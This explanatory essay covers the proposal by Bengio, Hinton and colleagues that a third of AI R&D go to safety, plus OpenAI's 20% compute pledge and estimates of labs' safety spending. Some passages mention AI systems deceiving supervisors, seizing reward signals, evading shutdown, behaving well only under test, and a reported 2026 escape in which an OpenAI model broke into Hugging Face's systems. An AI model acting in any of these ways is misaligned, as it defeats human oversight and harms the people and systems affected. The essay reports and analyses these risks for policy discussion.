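# The proposal that at least one-third of AI research and development spending go to safety and ethics

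## What the authors asked for in 2023 and 2024, and why

On 24 October 2023, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, called on major technology companies and public funders to give at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. *Science* published a revised version seven months later, *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), with the same fraction. The request is not binding, and it takes up a single sentence in a paper that is mostly about the dangers of advanced AI and what governments should do about them.

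The 2023 version had 24 authors. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Yao was its first winner from China. Stuart Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Daniel Kahneman held a Nobel prize in economics. The group also included the historian Yuval Noah Harari and scholars of law and public policy from Toronto, Beijing and Shanghai. It deliberately included almost no one from industry. Russell told TIME that the group wanted to offer thinking "reasonably free of influence from vested interests", and a co-author commenting under a forum copy of the paper said the absence of companies was one of its attractions. The exception was Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley professor who was also president and chief scientist of the robotics company Covariant.

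The paper came out, as VentureBeat noted, the week before politicians, technology executives and academics met at Bletchley Park in England for the first international summit on AI safety. Earlier that year, one public statement had asked laboratories to pause training the largest models for six months, and another had ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By October, Russell said, governments accepted that the risks were real and were asking what to do. TIME pointed out that the paper's recommendations closely matched the most popular policies in a survey of experts from that May.

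The *Science* version appeared on 20 May 2024, a day before the next summit opened in Seoul. Its twenty-five authors included one newcomer, the computer vision researcher Trevor Darrell. According to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), the authors thought governments had done too little in the six months since Bletchley.

### What the words cover

An AI research budget is what a company or public funder spends on AI research and development, including staff and compute, the computing power used to train, study or run AI models. Capability research aims to make AI systems more powerful. Safety research aims to make them less likely to cause harm, or to detect and limit the harm they do cause. A safety share is safety research as a fraction of some total. That total has to be specified, because the same company's share can differ depending on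 whether it is measured in money, compute, staff or publications.

Bengio and colleagues wrote of an "AI R&D budget" in both versions without defining it, so companies could calculate their safety share in very different ways. Suppose a company puts a third of its researchers on safety but gives them a tenth of its chips. It would meet the call by headcount but miss it by spending, and miss it badly if chips cost the company more than salaries. Safety and capability research also overlap. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, makes it less likely to produce harmful ones and makes it a better product. Bengio and colleagues also didn't list the "major tech companies" they had in mind or say how large a company must be to count.

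The call applies to public funders on the same terms as companies, though some press accounts left this out. BetaKit's *Hinton, Bengio, among 24 expert signatories with policy-focused AI recommendations* described it as applying only to industry labs. In the Oxford announcement, Frank Hutter, a co-author at the University of Freiburg, said he expected regulation to give companies an economic reason to move resources from more powerful systems to safer ones, but that universities needed more public money for trustworthy AI.

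### From five research problems to nine

In 2023 the authors wanted the third to go to "ensuring safety and ethical use", and they placed the request directly after a list of five research problems. In 2024 they tied the money to the problems themselves. By then the list had grown to nine, in two groups. Five of the nine need breakthroughs, in the authors' view, before anyone can build AI that is reliably safe:

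- Oversight and honesty: a more capable system is better at exploiting gaps in how people supervise and test it, for instance by giving answers that are false but persuasive.
- Robustness: AI systems behave unpredictably in situations unlike those they met in training, or when someone designs an input to trip them up. Larger models do better on some of this and worse on other parts.
- Interpretability and transparency: developers could test large models only by trial and error, so the authors wanted ways to understand a model's inner workings.
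- Inclusive AI development: AI will affect many populations, and developers need methods to reduce bias and to take those populations' values into account.
- Emerging challenges: future systems may fail in ways that researchers have seen only in theory or in the laboratory. A system might take control of the signal that rewards it in training, or find a way around the mechanism for shutting it down.

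Progress on the remaining four would help governments match their rules to the size of the risk, or would limit the damage when safety measures and rules fail:

- Evaluation for dangerous capabilities: developers need tests for abilities such as hacking or social manipulation. A test can show that a model has such an ability, but it cannot reliably show that the ability is absent, because a slightly different set-up may bring it out.
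- Evaluating alignment: this concerns whether a system would use a dangerous ability, as opposed to whether it could. Watching its behaviour may not be enough, since an advanced system might behave well only while under test.
- Risk assessment: the danger from a model also depends on the society that uses it, and nobody had a rigorous way to estimate risk for systems with such broad uses.
- Resilience: some people will misuse AI whatever the rules, so society needs ways to detect and resist AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological threats and influence campaigns.

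Four of the five problems listed in 2023 reappeared in 2024 with little change. The fifth, "risk evaluations", became three entries, and inclusive development and resilience were new. The longer list makes the one-third target somewhat easier to reach. Under the 2024 wording, a company's work on bias clearly counts, as does a public funder's programme on defending hospitals against AI-assisted hacking. The authors did not specify how to divide the spending among the nine problems, so a company could in principle meet the target while spending almost nothing on oversight or interpretability, the problems closest to the authors' fear of losing control of AI.

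The 2024 version added a suggestion that governments offer prizes and advance market commitments as well as ordinary research grants. An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a result once it exists. For example, a government might promise to pay for a tool that detects deception in AI models if the tool passes a stated test. The public then pays only for success. But these commitments make a fixed share of spending harder to calculate, because a government that promises $100 million for such a tool may spend nothing for years, and the authors did not say whether a promise counts towards the third.

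### The argument for more safety research

Bengio and colleagues began their case with the speed of AI progress. In 2019, OpenAI's language model GPT-2 could not reliably count to ten, and four years later AI systems were writing software and producing photorealistic scenes on demand. The authors argued that rapid progress could continue because technology companies had the cash to make their latest training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger, and AI tools had begun to take over some of the programming and data collection that go into building AI. They saw no fundamental reason for progress to stop at the human level. They asked readers to take seriously the possibility that general-purpose systems would outperform people in many critical areas within that decade or the next, and their argument rests only on that possibility.

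In 2023 the authors wrote that more capable systems alone were unlikely to solve some safety problems. In 2024 they wrote more firmly that more compute and bigger models would not solve these problems, which needed research of their own. Most of the rest of their argument depends on this claim. If it were false, fast progress would be less worrying, capability research would double as safety research, and a separate safety budget would add little. The work they cited in support includes a 2023 collection of tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. The evidence is mixed, and the authors themselves granted that some aspects of robustness improve with scale. Still, the argument requires only that scale leave some important problems unsolved, and a good candidate is supervising a system that is better than its supervisors at finding loopholes.

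The authors' next reason was that safety research is neglected. In the 2024 version, they estimated that safety accounts for 1–3% of AI publications, and reasoned that more research may well bring progress because so little has been done. This is plausible, and they rightly cautioned that some problems may need breakthroughs and that they did not know whether technical work could solve them in time. But the estimate measures publications, while the proposal concerns spending. A company can spend heavily on safety work that it never publishes, and even more on unpublished capability work, so the 1–3% is weak evidence of how any company divides its budget.

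Finally, the authors argued that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. Preparing too early would mean paying for some research before it was needed, but if powerful AI arrived soon and nobody had done the research, they thought the harm could include an irreversible loss of human control. They pointed out that the world took decades to acknowledge climate change, and warned that for AI decades could be too long.

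In the paper's section on governance, the authors also explained why companies might not shift spending toward safety on their own. They compared AI developers to manufacturers who release waste into rivers, because a developer collects the gains from a more powerful system while much of the harm falls on other people. A company that slows down to do safety work may also fall behind one that does not.

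These arguments make a decent case for spending much more on safety research and for starting early. If scale will not solve the problems, the money has to go to safety work specifically, and the low publication count suggests that the field has room to grow. But someone who accepted every argument could as well choose a fifth or a half as one-third. Justifying a particular fraction would require an economic model of how much risk an extra dollar removes, how quickly that benefit shrinks as the field runs short of trained people and good ideas, and what society loses when capability research slows. The main text has no such model. One-third would also be a large increase, between eleven and thirty-three times the existing share if money is divided as papers are.

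The references do not explain why the fraction is one-third. The authors cite one work beside the request, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 paper on open research problems by Dan Hendrycks and three colleagues. They also issued a policy supplement alongside the 2023 version. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), a notice from Russell's research centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, quotes the supplement's opening, which restates the risks and urges governments and laboratories to act. BetaKit reported that the supplement covered oversight of the most advanced models, protection for whistleblowers, licensing and registration, and powers to audit and to pause development. The fraction is most naturally read as a round number meaning "a large part". In the 2024 Oxford announcement, Gillian Hadfield, a co-author and legal scholar at Toronto, said that a third "should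 be the minimum".

### "Comparable to their funding for AI capabilities"

Both versions describe the third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". But if a company's entire AI research budget goes to either safety or capabilities, a third for safety leaves twice as much for capabilities. The two shares are equal only if another third goes to something else, such as turning an existing model into a product. A company with an AI research budget of $9 billion would then spend $3 billion on each of the three.

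Let *s* be the fraction of the budget that goes to safety and *o* the fraction that goes to other work. Capability research gets the remainder, 1 − *s* − *o*, so safety spending equals capability spending when *s* = (1 − *o*)/2. A company with no other work would have to give safety half its budget to match capabilities, while one that spends a third on other work would have to give safety a third. A company that spends 60% on other work would need to give safety only a fifth, and if it gave a full third, it would spend five times as much on safety as on capabilities. "At least one-third" and "equal to capabilities" therefore coincide only when other work takes a third of the budget, and the authors did not say they were assuming that.

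The authors may not have meant equal spending. A one-to-two ratio of safety spending to other spending is comparable in the everyday sense that the amounts are of the same order, and it would be a great change from a world that they say spends "far less" on safety. Or they may have written "at least" because they saw a third as the minimum and hoped for parity.

Earlier statements by Bengio and Hinton lend some support to parity. Fortune (2023) reported a 5 May tweet in which Hinton wanted development to continue but asked for "comparable resources" to make AI safe. *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety* (Hemmadi, 2023) reported that both men had previously argued for a ratio as high as one to one. One-third may have been a figure that all two dozen signatories could accept, but this is a guess. Hadfield repeated the request in May 2024, again using "comparable"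 without explanation. The ambiguity matters when checking whether a company has complied. If a laboratory does only safety and capability research, the target is a third of its research spending on one reading and half on the other.

### The other requests

The authors did not expect funding alone to be enough, so they also wanted governments to hold the developers of the most advanced systems liable for harms that they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, partly because liability gives companies a reason to invest in safety. In 2024 they also asked for safety cases, a practice from industries such as aviation in which the developer must argue, with evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable, so that regulators do not have to prove it dangerous. Until such rules were in place, they wanted companies to publish if-then commitments, naming the safety measures they would take if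 a model turned out to have a particular dangerous ability. Russell emphasized the laws, describing the *Science* paper as a call for "strict regulation by governments, not voluntary codes of conduct written by industry". Safety cases and if-then commitments both depend on research that the one-third would fund. A developer cannot write a convincing safety case without good evaluations, and an if-then commitment is of little use if nobody can tell whether a model has the dangerous ability. Demanding liability rules and safety cases would in turn push companies to spend more on safety even without a spending target. For companies, the one-third target therefore matters most while those laws are missing. This does not apply to public funders, because liability for a model's harms gives a research council no reason to change its grants.

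## How the call was received and what was promised, 2023 to 2026

Reuters led its 24 October report on the 2023 paper with the one-third call, then turned to legal liability. Insurance Journal also carried the report. By May 2024 the fraction was less prominent. The University of Oxford's announcement of the *Science* version led with recommendations that governments fund expert oversight bodies, require rigorous risk assessments, and pass rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities. It emphasized funding for regulators, comparing the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion. The one-third call appeared further down, in quotations from Gillian Hadfield.

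Some companies objected to regulation, telling the press that they would face high compliance costs and disproportionate liability. Stuart Russell called this complaint "ridiculous" and said that sandwich shops were more heavily regulated than AI companies. The exchange has little to do with research budgets, since a company could give a third of its research budget to safety and still oppose every liability law.

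Little published criticism dealt with the fraction itself, perhaps because companies could ignore a voluntary request without consequence. Critics have mostly disputed the premises, and the best-known recent examples date from 2026. In September of that year Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said of Geoffrey Hinton that "all of his predictions have been wrong". Huang also called Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% risk of human extinction from AI within decades "not grounded on science". *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reported Hinton's reply that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing.

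Huang has a point about Hinton's estimate, since the *Science* paper lists risk assessment among the unsolved problems. But the paper's case for spending doesn't depend on that estimate. It requires only that the risk be large enough to justify the research, and if nobody can measure the risk well, that is a reason to fund better measurement. Someone who thinks the danger is tiny can still reasonably refuse to spend a third of a research budget on it.

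Others worry that talk of extreme risks draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as algorithmic discrimination. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues replied in the 2023 paper that this was "not a question of either/or" because present and future harms often share causes and solutions. They cited an essay on the same theme that Jan Brauner, one of the paper's authors, had co-written for TIME that August. The reply fits the wording of the request, which covers ethical use as well as safety. It is less complete about budgets, since a dollar spent on preventing a loss of control is often unavailable for reducing bias. Still, if safety and ethics together now receive a few per cent of a budget, raising them to a third would let both grow several times over.

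### Who repeated the figure

The one-third figure spread first through the authors' own network. In October 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, who all co-wrote the paper, convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists at Ditchley Park near Oxford. The participants published a statement on 31 October, a week after the paper. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), they called on leading AI developers to commit at least one-third of their AI research and development to safety, and on government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance "in at least the same proportion".

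Six of the nineteen signatories had also co-written the paper. The other thirteen included Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, so the statement widened support for the one-third minimum. HongJiang Zhang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also signed, so the minimum had the support of several prominent researchers at Chinese institutions as well as Western ones.

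The statement differs from the paper in ways that affect what counts toward the target. It uses "AI safety" instead of "safety and ethical use", so a company could less easily count general work on ethics. It also omits the phrase about funding "comparable" to capabilities, which raised the question of whether the authors wanted equal funding. The Chinese text is more exact than the English because it refers to research and development *funds* and to safety *research*, so under that wording a company could not meet the target by headcount alone.

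In a September 2024 letter covered by Fortune (2024), Yao, Bengio, Hinton and others proposed global funds for research on safety and verification. They also proposed national authorities to respond to AI incidents and, eventually, a new international body. A shared fund could pay for a great deal of safety research without changing how any company divides its own budget. It would also let researchers work independently of the companies whose models they study.

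Hinton used the fraction again in 2025, in CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, but applied it to computing power instead of the research budget. He wanted companies to give safety research "like a third" of their compute, compared with the much smaller fraction he said it was getting. If Hinton meant all of a company's compute, including the chips used to serve customers, a company that uses most of its chips for customers might have to give safety nearly all the rest. If he meant only the compute used for research and development, the target is much closer to the original one.

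CBS News asked the AI laboratories it mentioned what share of their compute went to safety research, and none gave a number. They replied that safety was important and that they supported regulation in general, though they had mostly opposed the specific rules lawmakers had proposed. A laboratory might have good reasons to keep this figure private, since it could reveal something about its total compute, but without the figure outsiders could not tell how far it was from one-third.

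As far as the public record shows, no frontier laboratory or government had announced a one-third share by December 2026. The closest any company came to a fixed share was a smaller promise that OpenAI made before the call.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than all humans combined. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The words "to date" limit the promise to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, though many people took it to mean a fifth of all the company's compute. Unlike a share of an annual budget, the promised amount would not grow as the company grew.

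The difference is large for a company that is expanding quickly. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in the first year of the pledge, all secured by July 2023, and doubled its capacity every year after that. If it set aside 20 units each year, it would keep its promise, but the safety share of its compute would fall from 20% in the first year to 10%, 5% and then 2.5%. Over the four years, safety research would receive 80 units, compared with 500 if it received one-third of all the company's compute.

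Even this assumes a generous reading of the promise. A source told Kahn (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024) that the team never learned how the company would calculate the 20%. It could mean 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, adding up to 20%. It could also mean 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. At 5% a year, the research in the example above would get 20 units in total, little more than 1% of OpenAI's compute over the period.

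The team received far less than 20% on any simple reading of the promise, according to the half-dozen people familiar with its work who spoke to Kahn. OpenAI reassessed compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" compute in between. The sources said senior managers routinely turned down the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. Most of the sources said the shortage got worse after Sutskever took part in the board's failed attempt to fire chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, though one said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. The team still published research that December on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said it had to give up more ambitious ideas.

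Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left the same week. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other jobs in the company. Days later, *Science* published the second version of the one-third call.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances, but their accounts agree on the main point, and Leike supported it publicly. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike on social media, thanking him and writing that the company needed to keep "elevating" its safety work, with more emphasis on testing the models it was developing. A later New Yorker investigation found that the team got only around 1% to 2% of the compute,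 on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's April 2026 summary. If that percentage counts chips, the team's share of computing power was even lower, because older chips do less work.

OpenAI maintained that it was keeping the promise. In a letter from Senator Schatz's office (2024), senators asked Altman whether the company planned to honour it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would continue to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, as NDTV reported. Altman gave a similar assurance in a post on 1 August, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*, saying the 20% would go to "safety efforts across the entire company".

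OpenAI was partly right about the original wording. The announcement dedicated the compute to aligning superintelligence and said the company expected many teams to contribute, so work outside the Superalignment team could count. But "safety efforts across the entire company" is much broader than aligning superintelligence. It could include filtering harmful answers from a product already on sale, which OpenAI would have to do anyway. Altman's post also left out the words "secured to date", so a reader could easily think he was promising a fifth of all current compute.

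The four years that began in July 2023 end in July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory still meet the literal pledge by spending most of the compute at the end. That would not help the disbanded team, and it would defeat much of the purpose of starting early. OpenAI never published a schedule or a way of counting, either of which would have made the promise easier to check, so the episode does not show that a fixed share is unworkable. It does show how much can depend on internal politics, since Kahn's sources thought Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence to win it compute.

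### What the signatories wanted in 2026

By October 2026, Bengio had lost confidence in safety work inside the companies. In an open letter published on 8 October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he urged safety-minded employees to leave. He wrote that companies had given safety research a lower priority while racing towards AI that improves itself, and that their safety efforts were not slowing the race enough. He acknowledged real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that outsiders lack.

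This advice is hard to reconcile with the one-third call, which assumed that companies could do useful safety research if they paid for enough of it. If a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, 200 of them in safety, and half of the safety researchers leave, its safety share by headcount drops from 20% to about 11%. Bengio presumably thinks that the people who leave will do more good elsewhere. He offered his own non-profit, LawZero, as an example, and said that Canada and Germany had that month committed more than $200 million to its work on AI that stays under human control. That is the kind of public funding the 2023 authors wanted, but the figure does not show what fraction of either government's AI research budget goes to safety.

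On 13 October Bengio and Hinton joined about 400 scientists from 34 countries in asking for an international body to oversee the containment of AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. That summer an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Other companies had disclosed similar incidents. The scientists wanted developers to initially isolate advanced models from outside networks, under independent oversight (Reuters, 2026, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*). The new body would set common standards and keep a register of serious incidents, which it would eventually publish.

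The scientists argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. A month earlier, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed an accord with the White House on voluntary safety measures, with no formal means of enforcement. Governments disagreed on whether more was needed. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, said the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems, while Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had suggested an international board to regulate the testing and release of models. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks from AI. Even if he is right, developers would still need better containment and testing, which the one-third share would help pay for.

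BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) reported that the letter's signatories wanted more emphasis on safety research and containment technology. But neither BetaKit nor Reuters reported any request for a fixed share of spending. By then the signatories' most prominent demands were to slow down, contain dangerous models and give outsiders power over developers. A company could meet the one-third target and still refuse all of these demands, especially if its total budget was growing fast enough for capability research to expand too.

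## What laboratories and governments are known to spend on safety

No laboratory or government is known to publish the share of its AI research spending that goes to safety research, which would show whether it meets the one-third proposal. Outsiders have to rely on partial figures, each measured against a different total. The most informative is safety research's share of one company's computing power during one week of July 2026, which was about 6%.

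### Compute

When CBS News asked AI laboratories in 2025 what share of their compute went to safety research, none gave a number. Anthropic gave one on 17 September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposed the company's use of compute as one of three things for the public to follow. Safety research took about 6% of Anthropic's research compute from 13 to 20 July, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Research compute here means the chips Anthropic uses for research and development, not for serving customers.

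Anthropic considered the estimate conservative because it left out work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as the compute that runs the company's safety classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous uses of a model.

The first omission, dual-purpose work, could be large, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how large. Under Anthropic's rule, none of the compute for training a model on people's ratings counts as safety, though someone applying the one-third proposal might reasonably count some of it. If dual-purpose work took 27% of Anthropic's research compute and all of it counted, safety's share would already be a third.

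Leaving out the classifiers is easier to defend, because the proposal concerns research, and screening is closer to an operating cost, like a bank's fraud checks. Anthropic does a lot of similar checking. IT之家 reported that one system reviewed more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August and blocked about 0.002% of them, while another flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. These checks may prevent harm, but developers don't learn how to build a safer model from the checks alone.

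Anthropic's strict rule makes more sense given the purpose of its measurements. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI systems advance. Someone who wants to limit capabilities research should worry most about capabilities work that is classified as something else. For this reason, Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, argued that it is much better to count harmless work as capabilities than to miss work that speeds up AI. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, likewise classified anything that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. A rule like this gives a minimum estimate of safety research, but the one-third proposal needs a best estimate, which would be higher by some unknown amount.

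A company's safety share also depends on the total used. Dean and Larsen illustrated the kind of disclosure they want from companies with a made-up example, in which 64% of a company's compute goes to capability research, 4% to other research, 4% to safeguard classifiers, 21% to customers, and 7% sits idle. If all the "other research" is safety research, the company could truthfully report its safety share as 4% of all its compute, 6% of its research compute, or 11% if it adds the classifiers to both safety and the research total.

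Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the 6% doesn't measure the company's total effort on safety. A researcher can indeed spend months studying an existing model with a tiny fraction of the chips that trained it. But the share would also be low if safety teams wanted more chips and managers refused, as Kahn's sources said happened at OpenAI. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the percentage alone, so it would help to know how much compute Anthropic's safety researchers asked for and how much they got.

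A single week is also a short sample. Suppose all research uses 100 units of compute in a week, including 6 for safety, and then a training run that used 40 of the other units ends. If the freed chips go to customers, the safety share rises to 10% even though safety research still uses 6 units. A full-year figure would smooth out these swings.

Press accounts disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. IT之家 reported it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research, in which AI systems do the work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported it as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research of every kind, which would not be a measure of safety. The EconoTimes version fits two policies that Anthropic discussed, since 6% would then correspond to reserving compute for safety and 12% to limiting the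 share available to AI research agents. Under either account, 6% is the figure to compare with one-third.

Anthropic did the classifying itself, and as a company that markets itself on safety, it has an interest in a favourable result. It described the measurements as prototypes and acknowledged that comparing laboratories would require common methods and independent checks. It plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams.

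No comparable figure is publicly known for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or any Chinese laboratory. The closest figure for OpenAI is the 1% to 2% of compute that its Superalignment team reportedly received, which covers only one team. So 6% may be the highest share in the industry or an ordinary one.

The 6% attracted little published criticism. IT之家's headline used another number from the same release, which said that Anthropic's model Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development work by August, up from less than 1% in February. In October the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin included that number in a list of complaints about Anthropic, along with the company's "massive" use of compute to speed up AI research. According to the summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answered that the practices Calvin listed were ordinary business and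 predated the call for pacing. He also listed steps that had helped safety and cost Anthropic money, including supporting SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, putting strict biological safeguards on its models, and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

Some of these steps were probably expensive, but none would raise the safety share much. When Anthropic turns down a sale, it loses revenue but adds nothing to its research budget. The one-third proposal counts only research and development spending, so a company with a low safety share may still have made real sacrifices for safety in other ways.

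### Money

Anthropic's stock-market filing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), was the best opportunity so far to learn how many dollars a frontier laboratory spends on safety. Its cover describes a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people the company affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. This duty does not set a minimum for safety research.

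The spending figures that drew attention cover much more than safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reported that expense for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, but gave no amount for safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, listed ten takeaways from a close reading of the filing, none of them about a safety budget. The first was that Anthropic had played down both the danger from AI and its own willingness to "pay real costs for safety". This is one commentator's judgement, and companies selling shares have good reason to sound ordinary.

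Anthropic's Public Benefit Report, which the company intends to publish every year, is organized around five goals rather than budgets (Anthropic, 2026). The first goal is to solve the technical problems of AI safety. Goals like this are arguably better to track than spending, since a laboratory can spend heavily on safety research that leads nowhere. However, they don't help readers calculate what share of spending goes to safety.

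Even when a company publishes no safety budget, its accounts can show how much its safety share might vary depending on which spending is counted. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI companies' finances, broke down spending at Anthropic and two Chinese laboratories, MiniMax and Z.ai. Compute was the largest expense at all three. Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, with $4.1 billion going to compute for research, $2.7 billion to compute for serving customers, and $2.9 billion to staff and everything else. Epoch called these numbers somewhat speculative because they came from press reports of the company's projections. For the Chinese companies, it used the detailed documents they had to release when they went public in January 2026. Compute made up 57% of MiniMax's expenses in the first nine months of 2025, and staff about 15%. At Z.ai, compute made up 62% and staff 23% in the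 first half of that year.

Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute in those six months and $72 million on staff. Suppose, for simplicity, that all the staff at a laboratory with the same costs do research. If it assigned a third of its staff and 6% of its research compute to safety, it would spend $24 million on safety salaries and $11 million on safety compute. Safety would then receive about 14% of the $255 million research budget, even though a third of the staff worked on it.

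The same reasoning gives a rough upper limit for Anthropic. Suppose that safety took 6% of its research compute throughout 2025, and that all $2.9 billion of its non-compute spending went to research. The second assumption is far too generous, because that money also paid for lawyers, offices and sales staff. The research budget would then be $7 billion, and a third of it would be $2.33 billion. Safety compute would supply about $250 million of this, so the other $2.1 billion would have to come from non-compute spending, taking 72% of it. Non-compute research spending was surely less than $2.9 billion, which would make the required percentage higher still. So unless a great deal of dual-purpose work counts as safety, Anthropic was almost certainly below a third in money as well as in compute.

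If research took the same 60% of Anthropic's compute costs as in 2025, and the week in July was typical, the company's safety research used something like $320 million of compute in the first half of 2026. Both assumptions could easily be wrong, and the estimate excludes safety researchers' salaries.

### Staff

Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated in March that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which suggests a few hundred people, since a large airliner holds around 300. Olson wrote that investment in safety roles looked like "a rounding error" next to the money going into more powerful systems.

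Compute is so expensive that the cost of almost any group of employees, including capability researchers, looks small beside a laboratory's total spending. Comparing the number of safety researchers with the number of all researchers would be more informative. Three hundred safety researchers would be 10% of a research staff of 3,000 and 3% of a staff of 10,000.

Any headcount also depends on whom it includes. Some employees study how to keep future systems under control, while others write usage policies, block abusive accounts or protect the company's models from theft. A count of only the first group will be too low for the one-third proposal, which also covers ethical use and misuse. Including everyone with "safety" in their job title could make the count too high, because many of them do no research. The dual-purpose problem applies here too, since training models to be both helpful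 and harmless is only partly safety work. Headcount does measure effort better than compute does for research that needs few chips.

### Publications

Publication shares are the oldest evidence on this question, probably because outsiders can count papers without a company's permission. The 2024 *Science* paper put safety at 1–3% of AI publications. The same year, Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated the share at about 2% for 2017 to 2022. Both figures cover the whole field, which is mostly university researchers with no connection to frontier laboratories, and the years they cover predate much of the recent growth in safety and capability research.

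*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), an analysis posted in January, looked at individual companies. It covered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog going back to 2016, 86 from Anthropic's going back to 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which begins in 2023. It used Google's Gemini, a language model, to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. It then rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to show how the share of safety work had changed over time.

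Anthropic's share was clearly falling. OpenAI's was rising, and Google DeepMind's was rising slightly, although much of DeepMind's output concerned applications and experimental capabilities. The author concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023, and that someone judging only by recent output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally.

The data are too weak to support this conclusion. The count covered Anthropic's main site but missed its separate alignment blog, where the company has published a good deal of safety research, including work on detecting lies and on how models can pass hidden traits to one another through training data. The author also suggested that the decline might have occurred only because Anthropic's product teams had begun to publish more. OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year, so reclassifying one post could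 change a year's share by 17 percentage points. The three companies' uncertainty ranges overlapped or nearly did. Titles are also weak evidence of what papers are about, and posts on a company's front page are not directly comparable to entries in an index of papers.

A better count of publications would fix some of this, but it would still miss most capability research, which frontier laboratories keep from competitors. They have much less reason to hide safety research, so publications probably overstate the share of a laboratory's budget that goes to safety. DeepMind is a partial exception because it publishes a lot of AI work in the natural sciences, which lowers safety's share of its publications but doesn't show how it divides the effort behind its main models.

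### Public funders

There is even less evidence for governments. Calculating the share a government spends on safety requires official figures for both its total spending on AI research and the part that goes to safety. No such pair of figures is publicly known for the UK, the US, the EU or China.

Budgets for government safety institutes are a poor measure of what governments spend on AI safety research. The US AI Safety Institute's $10 million a year was far below a third of federal spending on AI research, which runs to billions. But that budget leaves out the grants American science agencies give for university research on robustness, bias and interpretability, all of which the proposal counts. It also includes work that isn't research, such as writing standards and routinely testing companies' models. These errors partly offset each other, but in a country with large science agencies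 the omitted grants are likely to be larger, so the institute's budget would understate the government's share.

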